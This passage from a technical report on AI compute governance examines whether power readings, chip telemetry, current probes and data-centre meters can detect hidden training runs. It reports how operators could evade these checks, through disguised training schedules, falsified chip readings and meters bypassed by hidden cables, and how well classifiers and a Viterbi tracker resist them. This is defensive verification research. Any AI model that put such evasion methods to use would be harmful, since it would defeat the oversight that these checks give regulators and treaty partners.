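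That gap is an assumption, though a reasonable one for identical chips, since measurements on three more A100s agreed to within 2–3%. If the gap were 0.2 picojoules, as it might be between chips from different makers, β would be 0.54. Production hardware may also be less uniform than four laboratory chips. *PRISM* (2025) compared more than 20,000 NVIDIA chips in production clusters and found that the time for the same matrix multiplication varied by 1.6% to 14%. It measured time rather than energy, but the variation is a reason to be careful with a reference reading from a handful of chips.

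The verifier also has to decide which chips to use. For a close match, it needs the same chip model the operator uses. But Baker and colleagues warn that chips from a manufacturer the verifier does not trust might contain hidden functions that distort the test. They suggest converting the code to run on hardware the verifier trusts, but the energy gap is likely to be widest on that hardware.

Clock speed is the more immediate obstacle. The verifier can reproduce the operator's energy use only by running the work at the same clock speed and voltage. Otherwise the result is off by the full effect of voltage, which Kimpson and colleagues put at about 1.5-fold, and β stays near 1. The 20% saving at EPFL came from the same kind of setting, so this is a practical problem for H100s as well. The chip could report its clock speed through protected hardware, the data centre could lock it, or an antenna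 next to the rack might pick it up, but none of these methods is ready to deploy for verification. For now, re-execution adds very little to a power reading beyond what a format check already provides.

In the last two rows, the verifier assumes more about what the operator would do but gets no further information from the data centre. The hidden operations that used the least energy in the experiments were multiplications by zero, which are useless for training a model. Kimpson and colleagues therefore measured a layer of a real language model, Pythia-6.9B, processing real text in two configurations. Each operation used at least 2.53 picojoules, five times the earlier minimum, so the same unexplained energy could account for only a fifth as many operations. They do not claim that all useful computation uses this much energy, and they measured a trained layer processing text, not a training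 run.

The final step excludes the overhead of a cold chip, because a chip that is busy throughout the period is not cold. This narrows the overhead range from 41.2 to 31.3 watts and lowers β from 0.071 to 0.059. About 70% of the 0.059 still comes from the overhead. A trusted reading of the overhead would lower β to 0.030.

Kimpson and colleagues also consider the assumption that hidden training would use 16-bit numbers, because 8-bit integers are unsuitable for training a frontier model. This gives 0.66 without re-execution and 0.23 with it. The assumption is plausible for an A100 but may not hold on newer chips. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) describes training on such chips in a 4-bit floating-point format, which can do more useful work than the chip could at its 16-bit peak. A verifier that assumes γ = 1 on this hardware would underestimate how much hidden training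 is possible.

### Why watching for longer does not help

Random errors in a meter largely cancel over time. If each one-second reading has an independent random error of 5%, the error in a day's average is only about 0.02%. Kimpson and colleagues therefore leave random meter error out of the calculation.

The uncertainty about r does not average out over a longer period, because it is not noise in the reading. If the declared work uses 1.10 picojoules per operation and the verifier has to allow for 2.19, the gap is the same on day 30 as on day 1. Unexplained energy and capacity both grow in proportion to the length of the period, so β stays the same, but the number of operations that could be hidden increases. At the illustrative β of 0.45, the 1,000-chip cluster could hide about 4 × 10²² operations in a day and 1.2 × 10²⁴ in 30 days.

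More detailed power readings may help, although longer ones do not. The bound depends only on total energy, not on how power varies over time. Real chips cannot change their power arbitrarily fast, so a verifier that modelled those limits could probably rule out some schedules. The pattern of these variations may also help to identify the type of work.

### Can the verifier trust the meter?

The formula depends on a meter that the operator cannot falsify. The sensor built into each chip would be the cheapest choice, but the operator controls it, and it is not very accurate. *Part-time Power Measurements* (Yang, Adámek and Armour, 2023) tested more than 70 NVIDIA chips, compared sensor readings with those from an external meter, and found errors of about ±5%. On the A100 and H100, the sensor sampled only 25% of the running time, and power could be very different during the rest.

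The A100 experiments relied on the chip's own energy counter, which is acceptable in a laboratory where nobody is trying to cheat. Kimpson and colleagues used measurement windows much longer than the sensor's sampling period, but NVIDIA publishes no accuracy figure for that counter on the A100, so they took their 5% error allowance from older chips. A constant error, unlike noise, does not shrink as the measurement window gets longer. On a chip that draws 400 watts, 5% is 20 watts, enough to add about 0.13 to the energy cap at 0.51 picojoules per operation.

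A separate meter is harder for the operator to falsify, but what it measures depends on where it is installed. Baker and colleagues note that a few ordinary meters can cover a whole data centre, while accurate readings for each chip may require a redesigned server with a device between every chip and its power supply. Meters further from the chips also measure power used by fans, ordinary processors and network equipment. At EPFL, Richart and colleagues ran two measurement campaigns at the same 700-watt setting. They recorded an average of 274 kilowatts from the power units in the racks in the first and 292 kilowatts from dedicated meters in the second. The dedicated meters covered more equipment and sampled differently. Spread over 320 chips, the difference is about 55 watts per chip, which is more than the entire overhead range in the A100 calculation.

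The verifier also needs to know that all the power passes through the meter. Baker and colleagues mention hidden cables and unmetered generators as ways to bypass it. They suggest inspections, tamper-evident housings and comparing the metered power with the heat the cooling system removes. Even a continuous meter therefore requires occasional visits to check the wiring.

### What if the declaration is false?

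The formula also assumes that the declared work really ran. Kimpson and colleagues state this assumption and treat checking it as a separate problem, but the bound depends heavily on it. As in compute accounting, overstating the declared work leaves machine time for other computation, and here it leaves energy too.

In the illustrative example, the narrow range of 0.80 to 0.84 picojoules per declared operation gave a β of 0.09. If none of the declared work ran, the verifier would still allow 0.84 picojoules for each declared operation, so hidden work could reach 0.5 × 0.84 / 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.89 of capacity, almost ten times the stated bound. A better meter would not reduce this figure. The verifier needs other evidence that the declared work ran, for example from re-running recorded parts of it to see whether they give the declared results.

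## Can signals from a single chip tell training from inference?

A chip can use the same total energy in a month on many kinds of work, but the way its power rises and falls within each second is more informative. Two groups have built classifiers that recognise AI training from such patterns. Gargiulo and Kulp measured the current in a chip's power cables, while Rahman and Tajdari used readings reported by the chips themselves. The classifiers were right 97% and 98% of the time on work similar to the examples they had learned from. When the researchers disguised the training, some detection rates fell below 50%.

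### Why training and inference load a chip differently

A chip can work only as fast as its arithmetic circuits can compute and its memory can deliver data. Multiplying large matrices takes many operations for each number fetched, so the circuits stay busy and draw a lot of power. When work needs only a few operations per number, the circuits spend much of their time waiting for data and draw less power.

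In a training step, the forward and backward passes are mostly matrix multiplication. The optimizer update does little arithmetic for each weight, so memory speed probably limits it. In Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings, the update, which inference lacks, appears as a brief quiet period and is the clearest sign of training.

However, Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, distinguishes two phases of inference. In prefill, the chip reads the whole prompt at once, and its speed is limited by how fast it can do arithmetic. In decode, it generates the answer piece by piece, and its speed is limited by memory. Processing long prompts is therefore much the same work as the forward pass of training.

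Rahman and Tajdari looked for this kind of overlap on an H100. They ran 286 configurations of non-training work, chosen as difficult cases, and measured the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic. In 101 of them, the ratio was in the range typical of training. A verifier that looked only at average load would confuse such work with training, so it needs to know how the load changes over time.

### Learning from labelled recordings

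Gargiulo and Kulp recorded many examples, labelled each one, and used software to find the differences, rather than writing rules for what training looks like.

Their probe, a Rogowski coil, senses the changing magnetic field around the cables that supply an H200, a successor to the H100. It took about 10 million readings per second for five seconds at a time. They recorded 17 open models with 4 to 21 billion weights, each doing inference and three kinds of training. They also recorded 25 tasks unrelated to AI, such as sorting numbers or sitting idle. They made ten recordings of each, which gave 510 examples of training, 170 of inference and 250 of other work, or 930 in total.

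Each recording contains about 50 million readings, which the software reduces to 30 numbers called features. Of these, 22 describe how the signal is spread across frequencies. The other eight describe its shape over time, such as how regularly it repeats and how much of the time the chip is quiet. None depends on the absolute size of the current, so the classifier can't just learn that training draws more power.

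The classifier is a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, such as whether more than a certain share of the signal is below 2 kHz. The software builds each tree from a random selection of labelled examples, picking the questions that best separate the labels, and then combines the trees' predictions.

Two forests run in sequence. The first separates AI work from everything else, and the second divides the AI work into training and inference. Rahman and Tajdari use the same arrangement. They explain that if a single forest had to choose among three classes, the trees' votes could split between training and inference, and "other work" might win even though most trees had classified the work as AI.

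To check that the forests worked on models left out of their training data, Gargiulo and Kulp divided the models into five groups. They trained the forests on four groups and tested them on the fifth, repeating this until every group had been tested. The forests classified 97% of the 930 recordings correctly. Labelling every recording as training would have been right 55% of the time.

The probe's high sampling rate mattered little. With only one in every 256 readings kept, or about 38,000 per second, accuracy was still 95%. Almost all of the signal from AI work is below 20 kHz, so cheaper equipment would probably be enough.

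All the recordings came from one chip, and all the inference was prefill, so the experiment is narrower than the number of recordings suggests. Prefill is a harder test than decode because it resembles training more closely, but a chatbot also spends much of its time in decode, which the experiment did not test.

### A second test for single weight updates

The 30 features describe a whole five-second recording, so one short update may barely affect them. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a test that looks for the update itself. It applies only to recordings that the second forest has labelled as inference, and measures the deepest brief dip in the signal:

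depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average) / (median)

If the signal has a median strength of 10 units and falls to an average of 4 for 20 milliseconds, the depth is 0.6. A steady forward or backward pass gives a depth near zero. An idle moment could also cause a dip, so the test requires more than half of the signal's power during the dip to be below 10 kHz. Updates meet this condition, whereas idle periods contain mostly high-frequency noise. If a recording meets both conditions, the test relabels it as training.

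Gargiulo and Kulp set the threshold for depth as low as they could without relabelling any of the honest inference or non-AI recordings, so by construction the test adds no false alarms on those recordings. It did add false alarms when they set the threshold on some of the recordings and tested it on the rest. The test's real false-alarm rate will depend on how often honest work produces a similar dip, which a five-second sample of 17 models can't show.

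### Using the chip's own readings

Rahman and Tajdari used far less detailed measurements but a greater variety of hardware. They read each of the nine standard counters once per second and collected about 117 chip-hours of data from nine types of NVIDIA chip, ranging from a laptop card to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. The 1,404 runs included image and language models, scientific computing, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. Some of the training runs were disguised.

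The software divides each run into windows of 5 to 60 seconds and calculates 166 features for each window. These include averages, extremes, how strongly power in one second predicts power a few seconds later, and how fast memory use grows. The second forest doesn't use the absolute levels of power or memory, which could lead it to identify a familiar chip or model instead of detecting training.

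The classifier was 98.2% accurate with 30-second windows and 98.15% accurate with five-second windows. After learning from eight chip types, it was at least 99.4% accurate on undisguised work on the ninth. It was much less reliable when it learned from only one type, and its accuracy often fell below 50% when it learned from a consumer card and was tested on a data-centre chip. A verifier would therefore need a varied collection of chips, but perhaps not every new model. The classifier has not been tested on chips from other makers, such as Google and Huawei.

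The 98.2% isn't directly comparable with the probe's 97%, because Gargiulo and Kulp tested on models their classifier had never seen, while Rahman and Tajdari tested on new runs of workloads their classifier could have seen before. An earlier version of Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, trained only on undisguised work, averaged 97.6% on workloads withheld entirely from its training. The two methods therefore perform about equally well on undisguised work.

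The telemetry classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of the non-training work as training. If that rate applied to every 30-second window on each chip in the 1,000-chip cluster, honest inference would cause about 88,000 false flags a day. These flags would probably be bunched together, because a workload that looks like training in one window is likely to look like it in the next. Rahman and Tajdari note that the verifier can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but will then miss more training.

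### Cost, control and privacy

| | Current probe (Gargiulo and Kulp) | Chip telemetry (Rahman and Tajdari) |
|---|---|---|
| Readings per second | About 10 million of one signal | One of each of nine signals |
| Length of recording | 5 seconds | 5 to 60 seconds |
| Hardware tested | One H200 | Nine types of NVIDIA chip |
| Control of the sensor | Verifier | Operator, unless special hardware protects the readings |
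| Installation | A probe in every monitored server | Software only |

Telemetry is much cheaper than probes because it needs no new equipment, whereas the 1,000-chip cluster would need a probe installed on every chip. At two bytes per reading, each probe would produce about 1.7 terabytes of data per day at the full sampling rate, or under 7 gigabytes at the lowest rate that Gargiulo and Kulp tried. A slower meter on the building's supply cable avoids the per-chip installations but mixes the signals of all the chips.

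Both methods pose some risk to the operator's secrets. Rahman and Tajdari call their readings privacy-preserving because the readings contain no weights, data or code, but an attacker may still be able to infer a good deal from them. *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (2026) reviews attacks that used software such as NVIDIA's power-monitoring tools to work out a model's architecture and training settings. Attackers have also recovered weights and private inputs from physical measurements. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026) reports that public cloud companies restrict access to hardware telemetry because of such attacks.

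Taking one reading a second probably leaks less information than taking 10 million, though neither experiment measured the leakage. The verifier could also process the signal on site and keep only the classifier's answer. The operator would then need to trust the processing equipment, just as the verifier needs to trust the sensor.

### What would make telemetry trustworthy?

Telemetry is useful only if the operator can't falsify it, and Monfared and colleagues point out that even the H100 has no sealed log of its own activity. A better classifier doesn't help if it receives invented data. Rahman and Tajdari say that an operator-owned chip would need three safeguards:

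- **A protected read path.** The monitor has to get its readings from a source that the operator's software can't alter.
- **Signed readings.** The chip has to sign the data with a key built into its hardware. Each signature should also cover a fresh random number, so that the operator can't send an old recording of permitted work.
- **Secure boot of the monitor.** The system has to check that the monitoring software is the approved version when it starts. Otherwise the operator could substitute a program that labels everything as inference.

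*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how the signing would work. Before any measurement, the chip creates a pair of matching keys, keeps the private one and shares the public one. It signs each measurement with the private key, and the verifier uses the public key to check that the measurement came from that chip and hasn't been changed since. The signature doesn't show that the measurement was correct when the chip signed it, so the protected read path is also necessary.

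Some of the parts already exist. NVIDIA says it builds a private signing key into each Blackwell chip during manufacture and never exposes the key to software. The chips use it for attestation, in which hardware produces signed evidence of its own state. According to NVIDIA, this can prove that a chip is genuine and runs authentic firmware. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes attestation as a signed measurement of the software loaded at launch. That could help with secure boot, but it doesn't record how much power the chip uses afterwards.

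NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence service already collects signals from chips, but it is a maintenance tool and was not designed for an operator who wants to deceive the recipient. A program on the host computer sends power, temperature and utilisation readings to a central service. NVIDIA also offers a signed integrity check, daily or on demand, for its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but not for the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The signatures cover the chip's identity and configuration, while the readings come through the host, which the operator controls. NVIDIA describes the service as opt-in and installed by the customer.

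Existing security features can hinder monitoring. Confidential computing protects a customer's data from whoever runs the machine by encrypting it and isolating it in hardware. NVIDIA disables all performance counters on the H100 when this mode is on. An article in ACM Queue explains that the hardware enforces this to prevent side-channel attacks. These counters are more detailed than the nine readings that Rahman and Tajdari use, but any usage data that helps a verifier may also help an attacker steal information.

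A rival state would also object that signed telemetry moves its trust from the operator to the chip's manufacturer. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) notes that the lack of public specifications makes NVIDIA's system hard for outsiders to analyse. A speaker in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that the relevant technologies exist "in a patchwork" and proposes extending them to whole data centres. Until somebody combines these technologies and protects the readings, telemetry will be weak evidence about an operator that owns its chips.

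### Accuracy against an operator who adapts

Protected telemetry would stop an operator from inventing readings, but the operator could still change how the chip runs its training so that genuine readings don't look like training. The probe has the same weakness.

Gargiulo and Kulp made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. For each disguise, they retrained the classifier with the other three and tested it on the one left out, which shows how well it might detect a disguise that the verifier hasn't thought of. The classifier caught at least 99% of the recordings for three of the disguises. It caught 48–88% for the remaining one, and the second test raised this to at least 98%.

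The 98% calls for some caution because Gargiulo and Kulp added the second test in response to this disguise getting past the forest, though they set the test's threshold using only honest recordings. The result is good evidence that a weight update leaves a mark that a suitable test can find. They didn't try a new disguise, which an operator who knew about the test might use.

Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari devised new disguises in response to the classifier and then retrained it, eventually covering 20 families of disguise. Once trained on examples of a disguise, the classifier detected it every time. In the last round, the simulated operator could examine the previous round's classifier, whose detection rate fell to 6% in the worst case. After retraining on all the other disguises, the classifier detected 87% of one of the two new families and 43% of the other.

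The ranges of 43–87% for telemetry and 48–88% for the probe measure different things. The telemetry figures are averages for two families of disguise, while the probe's range is a 95% interval for a single disguise, based on the variation between 17 models. The telemetry test was also harder in one respect, because the operator in that test had studied the classifier.

A verifier that detects training in 48% of recordings can't count on catching it by watching for a month, because a disguise that works once on a particular model will probably keep working. Ten recordings would catch the training 99.9% of the time if each were an independent chance. In a later experiment, Kimpson applied two published versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier to new recordings from an H200, which included three runs of hidden training. The version trained only on honest work failed to flag any window from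 one of those runs, so watching for longer would not have helped.

The version trained with disguised examples caught all three runs, but it also labelled all of the honest prefill as training. This is surprising, since prefill was the one kind of inference in its original examples. Kimpson's model was more than 20 times smaller than any of theirs and his equipment sampled more slowly, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. Still, a verifier would face similar differences in the field and couldn't have predicted from the 97% which of the two versions would fail, or how.

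Sources disagree about how much the operator will know about the classifier. Rahman and Tajdari call an operator with inside knowledge of it "a disaster scenario for governance", comparable to the theft of the regulator's software. The blog post *Whitebox evasion is the baseline for GPU workload* argues that states that distrust each other should normally assume the operator has this knowledge, because each state will insist on inspecting the detector before agreeing to it. That seems right for a treaty, and it makes the 43% more relevant than the 98%. A domestic regulator has a better chance of keeping its classifier secret. The post suggests publishing the algorithm but keeping the measurement schedule secret. This would help a verifier that takes occasional samples, but adds little if a probe already records and analyses every second.

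Disguising training also slowed it by 28–69% in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests. If the same held for a large run, the 1,000-chip cluster would need 13 months to more than two and a half years to reach the European threshold, instead of 290 days. But according to the post, an actor with non-commercial motives may be willing to pay and wait.

Large training runs may also be easier to detect because they have to coordinate many chips. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6% of disguised training spread over several chips in one server. But they tested at most eight chips, and they devised those disguises before the round in which the operator could examine the classifier. A second sensor can also help. On a desktop computer with a meter at the wall socket, some disguised runs used 180–230 watts outside the graphics chip, compared with 68–80 watts for honest AI and scientific work. The chip's own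 readings did not include this extra power.

Retraining is harder outside the laboratory. Rahman and Tajdari could reach 100% on each disguise because they had created it and could label the recordings. A verifier gets no labelled examples from a real operator whose disguise works, so it has to invent likely disguises or use a method that learns only from recordings of the declared work.

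## Can a meter for a whole data centre detect training?

A detector that looks for the training cycle needs no examples of disguised work. Kimpson and colleagues built one for a single meter on a data centre's supply cable. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, at a 1% false-alarm rate. Only one of the eight hiding strategies they tried worked in most five-minute windows, and it made training much less efficient. However, the detector has not been tested on power readings from a real data centre, and some operators already smooth out the power swings it looks for because large swings can damage the electricity grid.

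### The training cycle in a building's power

In synchronous training, the chips all compute at the same time and then exchange results. Each round of computing and exchanging is an iteration, and the number of iterations per second is the cadence. The simulations use a model from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025), where computing takes 55–80% of each iteration and power is about 30% lower for the rest. If the 1,000-chip cluster uses 700-watt chips, its power would drop by about 0.2 megawatts roughly once a second.

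Real drops in power can be deeper. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) puts the drop at 80% for an H100, and estimates that a job on 50,000 chips might swing between 35 and 7 megawatts.

A power recording can be broken down into waves of different frequencies, and its spectrum shows how strong each wave is. A cycle that repeats 0.9 times a second produces a narrow peak, called a line, at 0.9 hertz (Hz). Inference power also varies quickly, but the serving software regroups requests at every step, so the variation spreads over a broad band of frequencies. Kimpson and colleagues deliberately made their simulated inference noisy. Between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, its power varied more than that of training, but its highest peak stood out far less.

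The line is easier to see at a large site. If the power draw of 1,000 chips rises and falls together by 200 watts each, the total varies by 200 kilowatts, compared with about 6 kilowatts if the chips vary independently and their changes mostly cancel. On a single A100, which has no other chips to wait for, Kimpson and colleagues found that the cadence changed the power by only about 0.4%.

The equipment between the chips and the meter should not blur a one-second cycle in power draw. According to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026), power supplies prevent a facility's load from changing in less than roughly 50 milliseconds, which is a twentieth of that cycle.

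### Why a fixed-frequency test loses the line

The cadence changes during a run because every step waits for the slowest chip. Studies of production clusters cited by Kimpson and colleagues found that overheated chips, congested links and overloaded processors can slow training by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours. A fault that slowed a run by 20% would lower its cadence from 1.0 Hz to 0.8 Hz.

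The simplest test adds up the power at each frequency over the whole recording and looks for the highest peak. Kimpson and colleagues used frequency bins about 0.02 Hz wide. A steady cadence stays within a few bins, but one that wanders over 0.4 Hz spreads the same energy across about 20, so the peak no longer stands out from the background. This test detected 98% of runs with no wander, 59% when the typical wander was 0.1 Hz, and 23% when it was 0.4 Hz. Another standard test, which needs an almost perfectly regular cadence, never detected more than 3% of runs.

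### Following the line with a Viterbi tracker

Kimpson and colleagues instead used a Viterbi tracker, a method that sonar operators and gravitational-wave researchers use to follow faint tones that drift. It has five steps:

1. Cut the five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. In each frame, measure the power in 23 frequency bins between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, spaced 0.0625 Hz apart.
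3. Score each cell with the natural logarithm of its power divided by the median power in that frame. A score of 0 is typical, and a score of 2 means about seven times the median.
4. Find the best path that takes one cell from each frame. A path earns the scores of its cells and loses 1 point for every bin it moves between frames.
5. Divide the best path's total by the number of frames, and raise an alarm if the result is above a threshold.

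In symbols, the final score is

V = (1/N) × max [ΣL − λ × Σ|jump|]

where N is the number of frames, L is the score of each cell on the path, each jump is measured in bins, and the penalty λ is 1.

The tracker finds the best of about 10⁴⁹ possible paths without trying them all. For each cell, it keeps only the best total of any path that ends there, then uses those to work out the totals for the next frame. The grid below uses invented scores for four frames and five frequencies, with running totals in brackets and the best path in bold.

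| Frequency | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.06 Hz | 0.2 (0.2) | 2.3 (2.5) | −0.1 (2.4) | 0.3 (2.9) |
| 1.00 Hz | 0.1 (0.1) | 0.0 (0.1) | 0.3 (1.8) | **2.2 (5.8)** |
| 0.94 Hz | −0.2 (−0.2) | 0.2 (0.7) | **2.1 (4.6)** | 0.4 (5.0) |
| 0.88 Hz | 0.3 (0.3) | **2.0 (3.5)** | 0.1 (3.6) | −0.3 (3.3) |
| 0.81 Hz | **2.5 (2.5)** | 0.4 (2.9) | −0.2 (2.7) | 0.1 (2.8) |

For the cell at 0.88 Hz in frame 2, a path that was already at 0.88 Hz brings a total of 0.3. A path from 0.81 Hz starts with 2.5 and loses 1 for moving one bin, which leaves 1.5. The tracker keeps the higher value, 1.5, and adds the cell's own score of 2.0 to get 3.5. The highest score in frame 2 is at 1.06 Hz, but a path from 0.81 Hz would lose 4 points moving there, so the tracker does not follow this stray peak.

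The best path scores 8.8 points and loses 3 for its moves, leaving 5.8, or 1.45 per frame. The best single fixed frequency, 0.81 Hz, scores 0.70 per frame. The threshold for the five-minute recordings was about 0.91, so by that threshold only the moving path would raise an alarm. A real recording of only four frames would need a higher threshold, because chance peaks have less time to average out. In one of the simulated inference recordings, the best path scored 0.73 per frame. The high scores in that recording were scattered, so any path either lost points for large jumps or included low scores.

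Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that only 1% of simulated recordings without a large training run scored above it.

### Results on simulated power

In each simulated data centre, one main job used 90% of the peak power, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. The main job was inference in the honest version and training in the dishonest one. The tracker therefore had to find one large run among the weak lines of smaller ones. Kimpson and colleagues generated 200 five-minute recordings of each version at every level of wander.

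The tracker detected every training run when the typical wander was 0.4 Hz or less, 99% of them at 0.8 Hz and 96% at 1.5 Hz. A wander of 1.5 Hz is extreme, because it is as large as the highest cadence in the model.

For comparison, they approximated the test that is in theory the best possible for a given false-alarm rate, which compares how probable a recording is under training and under inference. Their approximation used the average spectra of both simulated workloads, which a real verifier would not know, and detected every run. The tracker was therefore at most 4 percentage points below the best possible test. The 1% false-alarm rate is less certain, because only two of the 200 honest recordings could score above the threshold. The true rate might well be 2% or 3%.

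The meter can be simple, but it has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. With each reading averaged over a full second, it fell to 32%, because a 1 Hz cycle averages out over one second. A meter that filters out fast changes before sampling, as many do, would need about 3.4 readings a second.

Existing data-centre equipment may not be good enough to detect training. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta site with 83,000 chips, where each rack's power supplies average their readings over one second and the system logs them every few seconds. The verifier would therefore need its own meter.

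### What hiding costs the operator

Kimpson and colleagues then let the operator change how it ran or scheduled its training to avoid detection. They assumed the operator knew the detector, the threshold and the meter's specification, but could not tamper with the meter. Seven of the eight strategies could hide many runs from the fixed-frequency tests, but the tracker still detected at least 95% of recordings in 43 of the 46 combinations of strategy and strength.

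One strategy could hide training in most recordings. The researchers tested two forms of it:

| | Form A | Form B |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute windows hidden | 55% | 73% |
| Extra compute to reach the same loss | 267% | 93% |
| Runs caught within one hour | 68% | 44% |
| Runs caught within six hours | 100% | 75% |
| Runs caught within a day | 100% | 87% |

Neither form slowed the chips down, but the model learned less from the same amount of computation. To measure this effect, Kimpson and colleagues trained a small language model, with 30 million weights, on 400 million tokens (pieces of text). They then checked how many tokens honest training needed to reach the same loss, a measure of prediction error.

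An operator would choose Form B, which hides more and has a lower overhead, so the lower end of the 93–267% range matters most. Tuning the training settings reduced Form B's overhead further, to 81%.

Form B's inefficiency does not stop an operator from passing a threshold that counts operations. The 1,000-chip cluster would still perform 10²⁵ operations in about 290 days, but the model would be only as good as one honestly trained with about half as many operations. A company that competes on the cost of its models might find this unacceptable, but a state that wants one secret model might use twice as many chips.

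The overhead may not be similar for a frontier model. A standard theory of training predicts an overhead of 53% to 184% for Form A, depending on how noisy the learning signal is. For the small model it predicted 163%, well below the 267% that the experiment found, so the theory is a poor basis for extrapolating to models thousands of times larger.

### Why a day is not 288 separate chances

A day contains 288 five-minute windows, and Form B left 27% of them detectable on average. If each window were an independent trial, the verifier would expect about 78 flags a day from a run using Form B, compared with about 3 from an honest site, and would almost never miss the run.

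But windows from the same run are alike. In the simulations, each run kept its underlying cadence and background jobs all day, and some runs were much easier to detect than others. Suppose the tracker flags 52% of one run's windows and 2% of another's. The average is still 27%, but the second run produces only about 6 flags a day, which is hard to distinguish from the 3 an honest site produces. For 15 of the 200 simulated runs using Form B, the tracker flagged no more than 2% of windows.

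To combine the windows, Kimpson and colleagues ranked each one against 5,000 honest windows. If p is roughly the share of honest windows that scored at least as high, the window is worth

e = 1 / (2√p)

A window that only 1% of honest windows match gets a value of 5, and one that half of them match gets about 0.7. The verifier multiplies these values together through the day and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. Two windows that beat all 5,000 honest ones are enough, so an alarm can come within ten minutes.

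For an honest site, the values average 1, and the chance that their product ever reaches 1,000 is at most 0.1%. This holds even if the verifier checks the product after every window and stops at any time, provided the windows are independent. A simulation of 2,000 honest days produced three false alarms, or 0.15%, close to that limit.

The test caught 87% of Form B runs within a day, but watching for longer would not catch most of the rest. The test multiplies the windows' values together, and three-quarters of honest windows are worth less than 1, so the product usually shrinks at an honest site. The product also fails to grow when a hidden run scores only slightly higher than honest work, as happened in 25 of the 200 runs. A better detector helps only a little. Detection of Form B rose from 28% to 36% of windows when Kimpson and colleagues added up the evidence from all possible paths instead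 of using only the best one.

The 87% is also an average over runs whose cadences the researchers picked at random. An operator that knew how the detector worked could probably evade it more often than those runs did. But even an undetected run would learn less efficiently, which is the better reason to think the meter would deter some operators.

### How well does the simulation match real data centres?

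These results depend on simulated power. Ko and Zhu based their model of training power on published measurements, but note that data for the next generation of data centres isn't public. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* also concludes that nobody can confirm the power signatures of real facilities without data from their owners. The inference half of the simulation has weaker support, because Kimpson and colleagues designed it themselves and haven't compared it with measured power. If power use during real inference has a more regular rhythm than in their model, the false-alarm rate will be higher.

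Measurements confirm that large training jobs produce regular power swings. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, reports these swings in a production job on H100s, with most of the variation between 0.2 and 3 Hz. The US power grid already has instruments that can detect slow swings of this kind, according to *Monitoring Oscillations from Large Data Centers* (Jenkins, 2026).

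However, the cadence may often be too slow for the tracker as tested. Choukse and colleagues report swings from once a second to once every tens of seconds, depending on job size. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives iterations of one to ten seconds, or 0.1–1 Hz, so part of this range is below the tracker's 0.3 Hz limit. In a published power trace that Jensen and colleagues analysed, the largest dips came about every 22 seconds, longer than the tracker's 16-second frames.

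A verifier can search lower frequencies by using longer frames. Recording as many 22-second cycles as the original tracker records one-second cycles would take almost two hours instead of five minutes. That is practical when a run lasts for months, but at lower frequencies, slow changes in cooling or customer demand might look more like training. The published results don't cover this case.

The results also provide little evidence about small hidden runs in large buildings. Kimpson and colleagues' tracker detected the main run every time, even when they cut its share of the power to 20%. But they gave the freed power to smaller training and fine-tuning jobs, which produce their own lines. In another experiment, their classifiers always detected a run when it made up half the metered load and unrelated work made up the rest. A 1,000-chip run in a building with 50,000 chips, most of them serving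 a chatbot, would be only 2% of the load.

A training run spread over several buildings may still be detectable. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* explains that if the sites train synchronously, their power use rises and falls together.

A verifier with a meter at each site could look for the match, and the same 2026 paper proposes doing so with readings from the grid. Training is harder to detect when the sites rarely synchronise, because there may be no shared cycle. Choukse and colleagues note that asynchronous methods avoid the power swings but can make the model less accurate or slower to train. Kimpson and colleagues exclude these methods from their claims.

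### Other loads with a steady rhythm

The tracker detects a regular cycle in the power, which loads other than training can also produce. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that did not train a model, including a power controller, a repetitive non-AI program and inference requests that arrived at regular intervals. They gave the verifier three classifiers that used several features of the signal rather than the tracker's score alone. At a nominal 1% false-alarm rate, every classifier labelled at least 97% of the recordings of each load as training.

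Such rhythms occur in practice. The power controller on a real A100 produced a line at 0.31–0.45 Hz, inside the tracker's search band, whenever the load varied. An overnight job that processes a large batch of documents can also repeat the same steps at regular intervals. The utility Dominion recorded a much faster two-hour oscillation, at about 14.7 Hz, in an area with many data centres. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* reports that the facility's owner traced it to backup power units.

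A persistent rhythm of this kind would also undermine the day-long test, which assumes an honest site's false alarms are independent. If a machine at such a site produces the same line in every window, the product of the values will soon pass 1,000.

Gravitational-wave researchers keep lists of the spectral lines their own instruments produce and discard any signal that matches one. A verifier could do the same for each data centre, but it would need access to the equipment to compile the list, and it could no longer detect training at any frequency on the list.

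Detecting training doesn't prove a violation, because most of the rules described earlier allow training below some number of operations, and an operator may legally fine-tune models in the same building. The line's frequency shows how often the iterations repeat, not how many operations each one contains, so the verifier can't tell from the frequency alone whether a run is over the limit.

### Smoothing for the grid's sake

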